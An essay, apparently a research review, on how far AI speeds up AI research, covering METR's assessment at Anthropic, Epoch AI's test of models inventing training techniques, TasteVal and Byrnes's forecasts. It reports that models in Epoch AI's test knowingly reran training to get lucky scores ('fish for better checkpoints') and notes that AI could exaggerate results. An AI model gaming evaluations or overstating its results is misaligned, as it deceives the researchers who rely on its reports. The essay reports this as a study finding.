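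Since r measures growth in efficiency relative to growth in research effort, it halves if efficiency doubles half as often, so an estimate of 1.4 becomes 0.7. Eth and Davidson had halved their range to allow for fixed hardware before these results existed, and that adjustment looks fairly good for pretraining. The halved range may even be too high, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. Without an invention of that size, progress at a fixed scale would have been much slower.

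The same history can also support a faster forecast. If larger computers make new methods worthwhile, the chips that companies already own may allow many improvements that nobody has looked for. Forethought imagines AI systems taking over research when training runs use 10^32 operations instead of 10^27. These systems might find many methods that would have been useless at the smaller scale. In that case, past progress at 10^18 operations would be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

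Post-training adds more uncertainty. A model can learn from its successes on checkable problems only if it sometimes succeeds, so this kind of training probably works badly for models below some size. Forethought suspects that the gains grow with scale but knows of no clean measurement. Other improvements help less as scale grows. A paper Forethought mentions found that strict filtering of training text helps small training runs, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

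A proposed international agreement would cap AI training runs at 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research on algorithms, because its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall depends on larger training runs, the cap alone would work for longer than they expect. Letting training runs grow while holding back better algorithms looks much harder, because each increase in scale makes those algorithms more valuable and easier to notice.

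### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

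METR's figure of about twice the old pace comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

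METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model, because METR added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result surprised even someone who takes a rapid takeoff seriously.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is less sure how much of it AI caused, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three out of four measures of ability, around the time reasoning models arrived. Those models improved roughly two to three times as fast as models that don't reason. So a new training method can change the pace as much as METR observed, even when AI is doing much less of the research.

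Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

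Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company wouldn't move 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would move about twice as fast. Kwa, who works at METR, makes a similar point about programming when discussing his model. If half of researchers' time goes to other work, and each result needs a fixed amount of both, even instant programming can only double the number of results. Researchers may write far more than twice as much code, but the extra code would mostly test ideas they would previously have thought not worth the effort. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his model.

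METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or remaining improvements would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This is some evidence against the views that computing power for experiments sets a hard limit on progress and that improvements are already near a ceiling. But METR changed its understanding of the bottlenecks several times during the work and isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic was also buying more computing power throughout, so we can't tell from its experience what would happen with a fixed set of chips.

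The index covers well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general. The period METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it's hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

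### Tests of AI as a researcher

A company can work twice as fast by having AI write its code, even if people still come up with all the ideas. Three studies from 2026 test what AI can do when it makes more of the decisions.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for post-training. Each model had a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique.

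On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times, that figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved this gain by copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, and their own reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). If a person has to check every result carefully enough to catch this, AI saves much less labour than its output suggests.

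Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data did better but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial copy of the published technique. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. These models had trouble making even a known idea work, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because the human technique was a success that someone chose to publish, and most human attempts to invent one probably fail too. A fairer test would give human researchers the same task and the same 3,000 hours. Epoch AI also tested only one technique, and the result could be quite different with another.

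Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both pieces of work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most other tests miss this weakness because they cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one answer might be slow to accept another, though they are also among the people best placed to notice a serious flaw.

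The results look very different when AI is given the question and only has to decide how to answer it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, and this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

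*TasteVal* bears on the computing-power bottleneck. If experiments would otherwise limit AI to speeding up research tenfold, getting the same information with 2.3 times less compute raises the limit to 23-fold. If that saving kept doubling every three months for another year, the limit would rise to nearly 370-fold. There is no good reason to expect the trend to last that long, and skill at choosing small experiments may not help a company decide what to try in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But labour can evidently replace some computing power, and AI labour may do so better than human labour.

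### Refinements and new paradigms

Together, these results suggest that AI speeds up refinement more than invention. AI is strongest where someone has already set the question and a computer can score the answer, as is the case for most work on making an existing method more efficient. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected roughly this, as they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

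Early versions of a new paradigm usually score worse than the established method, and even the Transformer has only a modest advantage over an LSTM at a very small scale. An AI that keeps only what immediately raises the score would therefore reject many methods that need years of development. In Epoch AI's test, models only had to come up with one more training technique within the existing paradigm, and those that hadn't seen the answer failed.

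There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, AI has made discoveries in mathematics that go well beyond refinement, including the proof that settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Mathematics may be an easy case, since a computer could check that proof step by step, but the result shows that models can find ideas that specialists had missed for decades. Second, models might do the same in AI research if someone found a test that could pick out promising new paradigms early, using little compute.

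AI can also help develop a new paradigm without coming up with the central idea. A researcher with an unusual theory of the cortex who couldn't afford engineers can now ask a model to write and test the code. Byrnes expects his algorithm to need few chips, so programming and running experiments may be much of the remaining work. But people with wrong theories get the same help, and an AI that exaggerates its results could lead them to keep working on those theories for longer.

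Rapidly refining language models could show how much further they can improve, but not whether a simple algorithm exists outside the current paradigm.

### Byrnes's prediction about research tools

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would stay in the same class as Google or PyTorch in AI research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its report on a July 2025 workshop that some observers similarly see AI's growing role in research as a mundane extension of existing software, while others see it as evidence that full automation is coming.

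Much of the 2026 evidence fits his prediction. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mostly by assisting people. McCandlish says that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The models in Epoch AI's test and in Kirgis and colleagues' study could run experiments for days, but they didn't produce research that experts would accept.

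*TasteVal* doesn't fit Byrnes's view well. A language model can now decide which experiment to run next and interpret the result more efficiently than the best of 24 experts, at least on short tasks, while a search engine or a software library does neither. The size of the effect is also a problem for that view. If METR is right about the cause, AI assistance accounts for most of a doubling in one company's pace within about a year, and it would be surprising if a new library had ever done that.

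The prediction is hard to score because there is no sharp line between a tool and a researcher. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. On a scale like that, a model can move from tool to researcher one task at a time. By late 2026, language models were doing enough of the research that "ordinary tool" no longer described them well, though people still supplied the most important ideas.

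Byrnes's stronger belief, that language models will never be good enough to do research on their own, is less plausible. It is already hard to defend for mathematics. It could still be true for AI research, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

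Byrnes's expectation of a fast takeoff after the discovery doesn't depend on who makes it, but AI help with the research could shorten the 5 to 25 years he guessed the discovery would take. If language models doubled the pace of that research, 25 years of work would take 12.5. But METR measured the pace of work on language models, where thousands of people already know what they are trying to improve. The people looking for Byrnes's algorithm may benefit much less from the same help.
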